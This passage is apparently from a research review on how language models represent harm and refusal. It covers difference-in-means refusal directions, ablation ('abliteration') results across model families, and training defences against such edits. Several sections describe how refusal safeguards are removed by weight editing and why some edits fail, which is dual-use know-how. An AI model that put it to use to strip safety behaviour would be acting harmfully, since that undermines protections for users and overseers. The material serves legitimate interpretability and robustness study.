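The cosine between the two directions averages about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the average cosine between activations and the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the overlap is small but larger than expected by chance.

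With a cosine this low, ablating the refusal direction would at first leave 99% of a signal along the harmfulness direction, although later layers might add less to that signal.

The low cosine similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence that harm and refusal are separate concepts than the directions' effects are. Activations at different tokens differ in many ways, so a model could represent one concept along a different direction at each token. The argument for two concepts therefore has to rest on how each direction affects the model.

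Harmfulness directions also seem to vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with its counterparts. This would make sense if the model recognized different kinds of harm in partly different ways and then refused them all in much the same way.

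### The reply inversion task

Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to opposite replies. They restated each request as something a user wants to do and appended a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

When asked whether a harmless request is harmful, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the unmodified model should answer "No". Adding a direction that represents harm should make the model classify the request as harmful and answer "Certainly". Adding a direction that only favors refusing should leave the answer at "No", which is also a word that models use to decline. For a harmful request, the unmodified model should answer "Certainly", and subtracting the harm direction should change the answer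 to "No".

The harmfulness direction passed both tests. Adding it to harmless requests changed the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction had quite different effects.

| Intervention | Expected if the direction represents harm | Expected if it only favors refusing | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
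| Add to a harmless request | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |
| Subtract from a harmless request | "No" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Subtract from a harmful request | "No" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests gave the most informative result, because the model's answer to whether they were harmful changed from "No" to "Yes". A push toward agreeing can explain this change, but a reduction in perceived harm can't. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests is less informative, because the answer would also stay at "No" if the intervention had no effect.

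Zhao and colleagues conclude from the harmful requests that subtracting the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm in place. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harmless requests show that subtraction itself makes the model more likely to answer "Certainly". That is also the correct answer for a harmful request, so the shift could have hidden any damage to the model's judgment. Swapping the two words would settle the question, because a model with intact judgment would then answer "No" for a harmful request, while the shift would still favor "Certainly".

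The researchers also applied the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction to just the tokens before the question, to change only how the model interpreted the request. In Qwen2, the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token of the prompt, including the template. The difference in results may therefore come partly from where they added each direction. Still, their first attempt with the refusal direction is a fair comparison, because it used the same tokens at which the harmfulness direction changed the answer.

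Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in the other models and with other questions, such as whether the request conflicts with ethical standards. They had to adapt the wording to each model because the smaller ones sometimes ignored the question and responded to the request. They describe the paper as an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

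### Fine-tuning and subtraction are not ablation

A model that has stopped refusing allows a more direct test of whether it still recognizes harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harmfulness scores of those requests at the instruction token barely changed, even with 400 examples.

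Both the model's recognition of harm and its refusal direction survived fine-tuning. At the post-instruction token, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean activation for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding the resulting direction still caused high rates of refusal on harmless requests, and the effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

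Fine-tuning therefore left both signals largely intact and must have changed how the model acts on them. Because the refusal signal remained, this result can't show what happens to recognition when that signal is gone. The result also complicates the claim that activations at the post-instruction token reflect whether the model refuses, since the model answered both groups of requests and the difference between their activations still worked as a refusal direction.

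Subtraction in the reply inversion task also differs from ablation. In the earlier arithmetic example, where the refusal direction had length 5, the two interventions change the component along that direction as follows.

| Request | Original component | After subtraction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful | 3.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Typical harmless | −1.8 | −6.8 | 0 |

Subtraction moves a harmful request further than ablation does, all the way to the typical harmless value. But it preserves the gap of 5 between the two kinds of request, while ablation closes it. Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the direction at one layer at a time, so later layers could write along it again, which ablation prevents at every layer. A judgment of harm that survives subtraction could therefore depend on information that ablation would erase.

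Early measurements on ablated models favor the two-stage account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that ablation left moral judgment nearly unchanged in OLMo 3, and *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that it left harm detection nearly unchanged in two small Qwen models.

### Where recognition turns into refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest support for two stages. They compared 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their base models. They examined the update that each attention and MLP module adds to the residual stream, rather than looking for one direction. They trained probes to detect harmfulness from the updates, and separately measured how far each update pushed the model toward refusing.

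To measure the push, they converted the residual stream into scores for possible next words, as the model itself does after its last layer. If $z_w(h)$ is the score of word $w$ given activation $h$, the evidence for refusal is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of refusing words and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of complying ones. The change in this quantity when a module adds its update is the refusal that the module writes. Weng and colleagues took the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, so that a module which pushes toward refusal on every prompt scores zero.

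Attention updates carried clearer information about harm than MLP updates did, especially in early layers, while MLP updates near the output wrote most of the refusal signal. Chat training increased the MLP modules' refusal writing in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, but it did not systematically make the information about harm clearer. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in chat models.

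To test the connection, the researchers altered attention updates early in the network, which shifted the evidence for refusal at the end. Resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that shift, far more than resetting later attention updates did. Information about harm therefore seems to pass from attention to the later MLP modules, which convert it into a tendency to refuse.

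These results agree with the earlier finding that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and they suggest that chat training mainly teaches a model to act on that distinction. Weng and colleagues measured base models without a chat template and chat models with one, which weakens the comparison. When they repeated it on identical input for six pairs, refusal writing still increased in all six, though its distribution over the layers varied.

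The finding that late layers write the refusal signal is less certain, because it partly results from how the signal is measured. Activations in the middle of a network don't correspond closely to output words, so the measure could miss a refusal signal there. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse when an experimenter adds it at a middle layer need not raise the score of "Sorry" at that layer. The comparison between base and chat models is more reliable, since the measure has the same limitation in both.

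In six Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer, recognizing harm and refusing were separated in time. Harm remained readable in the activations throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle than at the start and end. The MLP layers' contribution to refusal stayed weak until just before the first word of the answer, when it jumped. The same jump occurred when the researchers switched the reasoning off.

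### Other models and methods

Evidence from sparse autoencoders also supports this view, though it concerns something narrower than a general concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues say that the harm features in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* often correspond to dangerous trigger words in the prompt. A feature that responds to "bomb" is different from one that leads to a refusal, but it would not help much in recognizing a harmful request phrased in innocuous language.

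In *HARC* (2026), researchers computed Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction in newer models, along with a refusal direction at the post-instruction token. The two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. The researchers report the same structure in five model families. They think a model can recognize a request as harmful without activating refusal where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

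*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested a similar separation by steering models along a recognition direction while they read ambiguous prompts. Qwen 2.5 and Mistral readily adopted the harmful interpretation, and they refused in more than 93% of the cases where they did. In a separate stress test, a very large increase in recognition produced no increase in refusal. The two results are compatible if recognition normally triggers refusal but isn't the same thing as refusal. The strength of this link seems to vary between models. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused refusals more reliably in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.

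Even after a model has recognized harm, later processing can change the outcome. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated held-out harmful prompts from harmless ones well. In two cases where the probe strongly identified the prompt as harmful, changing one decision later in the network switched the final answer between safe and unsafe, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

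Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed harm through the layers of four models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. At each layer they fitted a separate direction $v_\ell$ that best distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones:

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $S_\ell$ describes how activations vary within each group. The formula starts from the difference-in-means and gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same kind differ a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and this direction was near zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rose to at least about 0.4 at the end. For harmless prompts, the cosine stayed near zero or fluctuated.

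This result shows recognition of harm developing gradually, but gives little support to the claim that it is separate from refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues expect to find refusal, and labeled prompts only as harmful or safe. A growing refusal signal could therefore produce the same curve. Mohammad and Bayazıt distinguish their directions from refusal directions conceptually, but did not measure the angle between them.

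### Refusal signals that a model does not express

A refusal signal may also fail to produce a refusal, as the fine-tuning results suggested. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied this with a persona direction, which is the difference between a model's activations when it is prompted to have a trait and when it is prompted to have the opposite trait. They extracted a compliance direction from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, added it at a late layer while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts, and then tried to restore refusal. The table gives the results for Llama.

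| Intervention in Llama 3.1 8B | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added earlier | 2.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at two later layers | 65.5% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% |

The results indicate that the model computes a refusal signal before the persona direction takes effect, although the title suggests the opposite order. This is why strengthening that signal earlier does not help. Zhong and Li themselves describe the persona as a gate on whether the model expresses a refusal.

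More than half of Llama's replies under persona steering were incoherent, so its fall in refusals does not measure compliance. The effect was also smaller in Qwen, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li's most prominent result is that removing the persona direction restored refusals to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it. That largely cancels the intervention before it can affect later layers. Removing the direction two layers later is a more informative test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, so the two layers in between had done only part of the damage. Removing it a further two layers on restored refusals to just 49.8%, so much of the effect must occur within those few layers.

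The argument against direct cancellation is that the persona direction has a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But both values are negative, so adding enough of the persona direction could still subtract a good deal of refusal. Steering also doesn't show that persona normally decides whether a model expresses a refusal.

If the gate is real, a two-stage account needs a third stage, in which a late part of the network determines whether the refusal signal reaches the reply. Ablation would then stop refusals by deleting the signal, while persona steering would leave it in place but keep it from reaching the reply.

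### The evidence for distributed refusal

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for a signal of the refusal decision that is separate from harm and did not find a compact one. Kwon used 70 harmful prompts under conditions in which Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 41 and answered 29. Since every prompt was harmful, the difference between the two groups' mean activations should represent the decision.

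This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of 0.06, but it predicted poorly whether the model would refuse. Kwon measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Predictor of whether the model refuses | AUC |
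|---|---|
| Harm direction | 0.640 |
| Refuse-or-comply direction | 0.648 |
| Best such direction across layers and positions | 0.727 |
| Linear probe on the whole activation | about 0.85 |

If a single direction carried the decision, a direction built from the decision itself should predict it far better than harm does. With only 70 prompts, each AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the first two values are indistinguishable and neither is far above chance. The value of 0.727 is also somewhat inflated, because Kwon picked the best of many.

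A linear probe's weighted sum is, up to a constant, the component along a single direction. The probe's higher score therefore shows that a better direction exists than the one difference-in-means found. It does not support Kwon's inference that the decision is spread across several directions.

Suppose, for example, that refused prompts produce the activation $(1 + n, n)$ and answered prompts produce $(n, n)$, where $n$ varies widely from prompt to prompt. The means differ by $(1, 0)$, but the first entry alone predicts the decision badly because $n$ varies by much more than 1. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly 1 for refused prompts and 0 for answered ones, so the single direction $(1, -1)$ predicts the decision perfectly. Unlike difference-in-means, Mohammad and Bayazıt's formula corrects for this kind of variation.

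Kwon also found no single component in the 1.5B model whose removal selectively stopped refusals. Disabling each attention head in turn, 12 in each of 28 layers, never reduced refusals. Disabling a whole attention layer also left refusal intact, except at the first layer, where it made the model produce gibberish. The same was true of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, which had no single component that selectively controlled refusal.

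This is good evidence that no single attention head is essential, but it doesn't rule out a single direction. Many heads can write along the same direction, as Arditi's early experiments on Llama 2 suggested. Kwon did not test individual MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The evidence on single directions comes from steering, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated the usual refusal direction at every layer.

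The full probe's advantage also varies by model. Across four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it beat the best difference-in-means direction by 0.06 to 0.12. It had no advantage in SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses only 63% of plainly harmful prompts. Kwon suggests that a weakly enforced refusal may not need a distributed representation.

Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a separate feature from harm. The claim rested on a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, close to the value Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 2. Mistaken refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words had exaggerated the separation. Zhao and colleagues built their refusal direction mainly from correct refusals, so the same error probably does not affect their figure, but Kwon's error is another reason not to rely on the cosine.

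Kwon's results are therefore stronger evidence against a compact decision signal than against the view that recognition precedes refusal. A model could recognize harm in one place, compute its decision through many components elsewhere, and still have a direction whose removal stops most refusals. This would also be consistent with the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

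### What would decide between the accounts

The two-stage account predicts that recognizing harm affects refusal, but not the reverse. Removing the harmfulness direction before the model computes whether to refuse should shrink the refusal component in later layers. Restoring only the refusal component should then bring refusals back, even though the model now classifies the requests as harmless. Removing the refusal direction should stop refusals without changing whether the model classifies requests as harmful.

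If refusal is distributed across components, restoring one should recover only some of the refusals, and restoring more should raise the refusal rate further. Removing the standard refusal direction might also weaken the model's judgment of harm, if the same components contribute to both.

These tests need many more than 70 prompts, including some that a model refuses and some that it answers without any intervention, with the two groups matched for harmfulness and topic. The experimenter could fit a decision direction on some topics, correcting for variation within each group, and check how well it predicts refusals on other topics. Patching the activation component along that direction from refused prompts into answered ones would show whether it causes refusals or only predicts them.

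A test of whether a model recognizes harm should not be affected by a general tendency to agree or decline. An experimenter could ablate the refusal direction at every layer and then run the reply inversion task in two versions, one in which "Certainly" means harmful and one in which it means harmless. A model that still recognizes harm would answer the same request differently in the two versions, while one that has only become more agreeable would answer "Certainly" in both.

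## Whether one direction is enough in newer and differently trained models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 models, all released in 2023 or early 2024. Most models of that period learned to refuse in a few stock phrases, so one direction may have been enough because of that training, rather than because language models in general represent refusal that way. If so, models trained differently should keep refusing after ablation. Some do, but this can also happen when the experimenter estimates the direction badly or removes it incompletely.

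### Four families and their predecessors

The developer of an editing method that does not use directions claimed that removing directions works on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by comparing two models from each of four families, an older one and a newer one released 9 to 23 months later. Young edited each model with three direction-based methods, under the same limits on search effort and on how much the edit could change the start of ordinary answers.

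Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. WildGuard labeled refusals, and the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful replies. The figures below for edited models are averages over the three methods.

| Model | Refused, unedited | Refused, edited | Harmful replies, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 42.1% | 35.0% |
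| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 66.1% | 18.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 21.5% | 56.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 58.3% | 27.2% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 14.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 13.2% | 71.9% |

After ablation, the newer Olmo model still refused much more often than its predecessor. The newer Qwen and Gemma models refused somewhat more often than theirs, and the two Mistral models refused about equally often. Averaged over the four families, the refusal rate after ablation was 12.8 percentage points higher in the newer models. But some of them refused more before any edit, and when Young subtracted that difference, the average increase shrank to 4.6 points.

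The small average change of 4.6 points is poor evidence that newer models are as easy to ablate as older ones, because its 95% interval runs from −32 to +41 points. The interval is this wide because the models varied so much, with a rise of 36.0 points in Olmo, a fall of 19.2 points in Mistral, and small changes in the other two.

The subtraction also assumes that any extra refusals in a newer model would remain after the edit. In Mistral they did not, so it shows a large adjusted fall even though its residual refusal barely changed. A simpler measure is the share of a model's original refusals that remain after the edit. This share rose by 43.4 points in Olmo and changed by at most 6.6 points in the other three families.

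Much of the variation between families is due to chance. The search for an edit involves random choices, and Young repeated the search with different random choices on a fifth, smaller pair of Qwen models. This changed residual refusal by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Among the four main families, only Olmo's increase after direction-based removal clearly exceeded this variation.

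Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had helped compile. On the other 772 prompts, all from public benchmarks, the edited Gemma 4 refused less than the edited Gemma 2. Olmo's increase appeared on both sets of prompts. WildGuard and both Olmo models come from the same developer, which might have biased the labels, but Olmo's increase was still 32.3 points with a judge from another company, compared with 36.9 with WildGuard.

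Differences in refusal between edited models did not always match differences in harmful compliance. The edited Gemma 4 refused 4.7 percentage points more often than the edited Gemma 2 but gave harmful replies 13.7 points less often. In Qwen3.8, at least 23% of replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Across all the edited models in the four families, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of non-refusals as harmful, while WildGuard labeled 55.8% as harmful. No human checked these labels, and both classifiers may have missed some harm because Young cut replies off at 512 tokens, a limit that about two thirds of the non-refusals reached.

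These figures also depend on how hard the experimenter tries. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models, and one version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the prompts. So the refusals that remained in Young's version could be removed. This does not show that one direction is enough in Olmo 3.1, since whoever made the other version may have removed much more than one.

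### Training that makes refusal harder to remove

Young's pairs differ in size, design and training data at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compares six versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, that differ in their pretraining data. The versions come from an earlier project that built safety into pretraining.

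One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that had passed a safety filter. The other four were also trained on unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material. Of these four, one also had tags marking harmful content, one had dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and one had both. Agnihotri and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation and used ChatGPT-5 to judge the responses.

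Before ablation, the version with only the filter and rewritten text refused the largest number of harmful prompts, but many of those refusals disappeared afterward. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced this drop. The version with all of these still refused most harmful prompts after ablation and had the smallest drop. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed rare throughout.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that training only on explicit refusals concentrates safety in one direction, while combining several kinds of safety data spreads it over many features, which a single edit cannot erase. But they did not test refusal training alone, because every model they trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on the rewritten text. The model became more robust when they added refusals. It is plausible that safety is spread more widely, but refusal counts can't establish it.

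Their description of how to find the direction also has a problem. They center the harmful and harmless activations each on their own mean, then take the direction in which the combined data vary most. Suppose the harmful activations are $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$ and the harmless ones are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Difference-in-means gives $(4, 0)$. After separate centering, both sets become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the method returns $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the difference.

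If Agnihotri and colleagues followed this description exactly, their method could find a refusal direction only when prompts of the same kind also varied along it. That may have happened in several models, since ablation reduced their refusals. In other models, refusals may have continued because the edit removed a different direction. Ablation did not reduce refusals in their Qwen 3 model, but Winninger stopped refusals in Qwen 3 8B by removing several directions.

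Shairah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on longer refusals that include reasons, to spread the refusal signal over more tokens. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ablation reduced refusal in these models by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in models without this training.

The proposed explanation is that a stock refusal depends heavily on the model's state just before its first word, so one signal at that point can control it. In a longer refusal, the model writes reasons for declining, and each sentence makes it more likely to continue declining. This can't be the whole explanation, because ablation removes the direction at every token, including those in the reply. If all the tokens relied on that direction, spreading the refusal over more of them would not protect it. Either longer refusals also use other directions, or a direction measured before the reply misses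 what the model uses while writing it.

Labunets (2026) provides some evidence that refusal can use other directions. Training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on refusals with more varied openings increased the number of dimensions in which refusal changed the activations, and ablating a single direction became less effective. Young mentions refusal using more dimensions as a possible reason for the increase in Olmo 3.1, but did not measure how many it uses in that model.

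Developers can also train models to resist ablation. Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10%. Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learned to refuse without it. They reported that attacks succeeded about 95% less often.

These results are fairly strong evidence that training determines how well ablating one direction works, but they don't show that robust models always represent refusal in more dimensions. Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against adversarial prompts, and its refusal representation moved to an earlier layer but still had few dimensions.

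### Other languages

Wang and colleagues (2025) translated prompts into 14 languages to test whether the refusal direction depends on the language of the request. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) summarizes their finding as showing that refusal directions transfer from one language to another. Translation replaces nearly all the words of a request, so the direction cannot simply detect particular English words.

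Models answer more harmful requests in some languages than in others. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in languages other than English. Ifebi and colleagues tested this problem in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. In the languages with the least training data, it failed to refuse nearly 80% on average, and in Yoruba it refused nothing.

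Ifebi and colleagues found that a linear probe could usually still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even in conditions where the models often answered the harmful ones. But the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction computed from English prompts. They conclude that the refusal mechanism was intact but that these requests did not trigger it. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer between languages, which would be hard to reconcile with a model using a different direction for each language.

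In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the probe did little better than chance in the late layers. The models may not have recognized those requests as harmful, or may barely have understood them. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, so the figure for Yoruba does not mean that the model gave useful harmful answers.

Both sets of results suggest that all languages share a single refusal mechanism, but that requests in some languages activate it much less reliably. If so, adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations on requests in those languages should restore refusal.

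### Models without attention

A refusal direction might also depend on attention . Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for one in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. Instead of looking back at earlier tokens, each layer of such a model keeps a running state and updates it at every token:

$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A} s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the state. The fixed matrix $A$ controls how quickly old information fades. The layer computes $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input, and these control how much new information enters. The layer adds its output to a residual stream, so an experimenter can ablate a direction there as in a transformer.

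Bosco and Srinivasan found that removing a direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They then tested whether a refusal direction from one model would work in another. They ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a rotation to align the two sets of activations, and used it to transfer the direction. Removing the transferred direction had about the same effect as removing the second model's own direction, while removing random directions had much less effect. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, another model without attention.

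Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the two models share a representation of refusal. This conclusion may be too strong, because they fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts. If the difference between the two kinds of prompt is the largest pattern in both models' activations, aligning the activations will map one model's difference onto the other's, even if little else matches. But a state-space model can clearly have a refusal direction, so attention isn't necessary for one. Similar training data may explain why such different designs both develop one.

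The effect also depended on where the experimenters estimated the direction. Adding a direction computed from a layer's own output controlled refusal, while adding one computed from the summed residual stream mostly produced broken text. Where they applied a given direction made little difference.

The residual stream adds up the outputs of successive layers, so a difference measured there can hide the refusal signal from a single layer. Suppose earlier layers have written a topic difference of $(5, 0)$ between harmful and harmless prompts, and the current layer adds a refusal signal of $(0, 2)$. The total difference is $(5, 2)$, which has a cosine of only 0.37 with the refusal signal. Ablating the direction of this total difference would at first leave 86% of the refusal signal.

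This cannot be a general rule, because Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from the residual stream and still controlled refusal in 13 models. It does show that an intervention may fail more because of where the experimenter measured the direction than because of how the model refuses.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a report by Yang and colleagues (2026) that this text can also carry a refusal. Young switched reasoning off, even in Qwen3.8, whose chat template normally starts a reasoning block. The 42.1% residual refusal in that model therefore applies only to answers given without reasoning.

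An ablated model may no longer produce the refusal signal when it reads a request, yet still write in its reasoning that the request is dangerous and that it should decline. Ablation does not remove those words from the text the model reads before answering, so it could still decline because of them. This would resemble the edited Llama 2, which went back to declining many requests when its system prompt contained safety instructions.

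Weng and colleagues' results for six Qwen models suggest that the final step may still be the same with or without reasoning. An experimenter could separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the ablation by giving the ablated model the original model's reasoning, and the original model the ablated model's. If both models refuse when given the original's reasoning and comply when given the ablated model's, the refusals depend on the chain of thought.

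### Why refusals remain after ablation

When a model still refuses after ablation, there are three main explanations. The experimenter may have estimated the direction badly, the edit may have left the direction in use at some layers, or the model may have a second mechanism for refusing.

Some estimates of the refusal direction are bad. Joad and colleagues got very different results from prompt sets that were the same size and came from the same dataset. Muhamed and colleagues (2026) caused bad estimates deliberately, as a defense, by giving Llama 3 8B decoy directions that mislead the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the success of one weight edit fell from 88.7% to 18%.

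After Young removed Gemma 4's difference-in-means direction, the model refused 90.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with 89.3% before the edit. Another method that also assumes a single direction reduced refusals to 40.4%, so Gemma 4 does not resist all single-direction edits. Other researchers have attributed similar failures in Gemma 3 to a few activation entries so large that they dominate the difference in means. Young did not test whether this happens in Gemma 4.

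Even when the direction is estimated well, an edit is incomplete if any matrix still writes along it. Young's direction-based edits did not change the embedding matrix and did not have to cover every layer equally.

The Gemma and Olmo models also rescale each module's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can reintroduce the direction even if the experimenter edited the matrix correctly. In the earlier example, the edit turned an output of $(5, 1, 5)$ into $(0.8, 1, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. If the model then doubles the third entry, the output becomes $(0.8, 1, -1.2)$, and its component along $\hat r$ is $0.48 - 0.96 = -0.48$.

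When Young corrected one of the methods for this rescaling, refusal fell by 19.9 points in Gemma 4 and by 3.1 to 7.5 points in the other three models. The corrected edit also lowered Gemma 4's scores on capability benchmarks by an average of 21.4 points, so some of its drop in refusal may reflect damage to the model. The newer Olmo model still refused 57.0 points more than the older one after the correction, compared with 61.4 points before it, so the rescaling explains very little of that increase.

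A second mechanism could already be active before the edit, like the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or become active only afterward, as in the self-repair that Prakash and colleagues observed. A few measurements on an edited model that still refuses would help distinguish either kind of second mechanism from the other two explanations.

| Measurement | Bad estimate | Incomplete edit | Second mechanism |
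|---|---|---|---|
| Component along the removed direction | Zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Remove the same direction at every layer and token | Still refuses | Stops refusing | Still refuses |
| Remove a better-estimated single direction completely | Stops refusing | Stops refusing | Still refuses |

The experimenter should choose the better direction on one set of prompts and test it on another. Even then, removing a single direction might stop refusal by disrupting two mechanisms at once. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model, and each correction would then remove only some of the refusals.

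Among Young's models, Olmo 3.1 is the best candidate for having a second refusal mechanism, but the evidence does not rule out a poorly estimated direction. After each of the three direction-based methods, it still refused between 41.7% and 68.3% of harmful prompts. It refused 10.8% after an edit that adjusts each matrix without assuming any direction. This is consistent with refusal lying partly outside the directions Young tried. But the edit can change each matrix in up to 50 dimensions, so its success doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses for refusal. One well-chosen direction might have worked as well.

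## What can still be read inside a model after ablation

A model that stops refusing after ablation may have lost the information that a request is harmful, or it may still encode that information without acting on it. Under the two-stage account, the refusal direction carries only the later signal, so the model should still encode the information. Researchers have tested this mainly by training probes on ablated models, and the probes usually succeed. But a probe's success is informative only if ablation could have made the probe fail, which we can partly work out in advance with algebra.

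### What deleting a direction guarantees

Deleting a difference-in-means direction makes the harmful and harmless means identical at the layer and token position where the experimenter measured them, as in the earlier worked example. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if two classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can predict the class better than a constant guess. The converse also holds, so if the means differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

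"Better" here means a lower average loss, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the probe's output $w^\top x + b$ is for a prompt of class $z$. The proof needs $L$ to be convex in that output, as the losses that train most probes are. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is then at least the loss at the class's mean activation $\mu_z$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(w^\top x + b,\, z) \mid z\right] \;\geq\; L(w^\top \mu_z + b,\, z)$$

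If both classes have the same mean, the right-hand side contains the same output for both, so it equals the loss of a probe that gives that output whatever the activation is.

This guarantee applies only to the prompts used to compute the means, and on new prompts the two means will differ a little. It also depends on the measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that, even with equal means, some linear scores can still be informative when measured by AUC, which depends on how pairs of prompts rank and is not a convex loss.

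After ablation, a model could still use a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that a trained linear probe misses. Suppose four harmful prompts have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four harmless ones all have the value 0. Both means are zero, so a linear probe trained on these values with a convex loss can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. Yet the harmful prompt has the higher value in three out of every four harmful-harmless pairs, an AUC of 0.75, and a cutoff at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight prompts correctly. An MLP neuron that activates above 0.5 would classify them equally well.

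At other layers and positions, the same ablation guarantees much less. If the harmful and harmless means there differ by $d$, ablating $\hat r$ leaves only the part of $d$ at right angles to $\hat r$, whose length is

$$\lVert d' \rVert = \lVert d \rVert \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(d, \hat r)}$$

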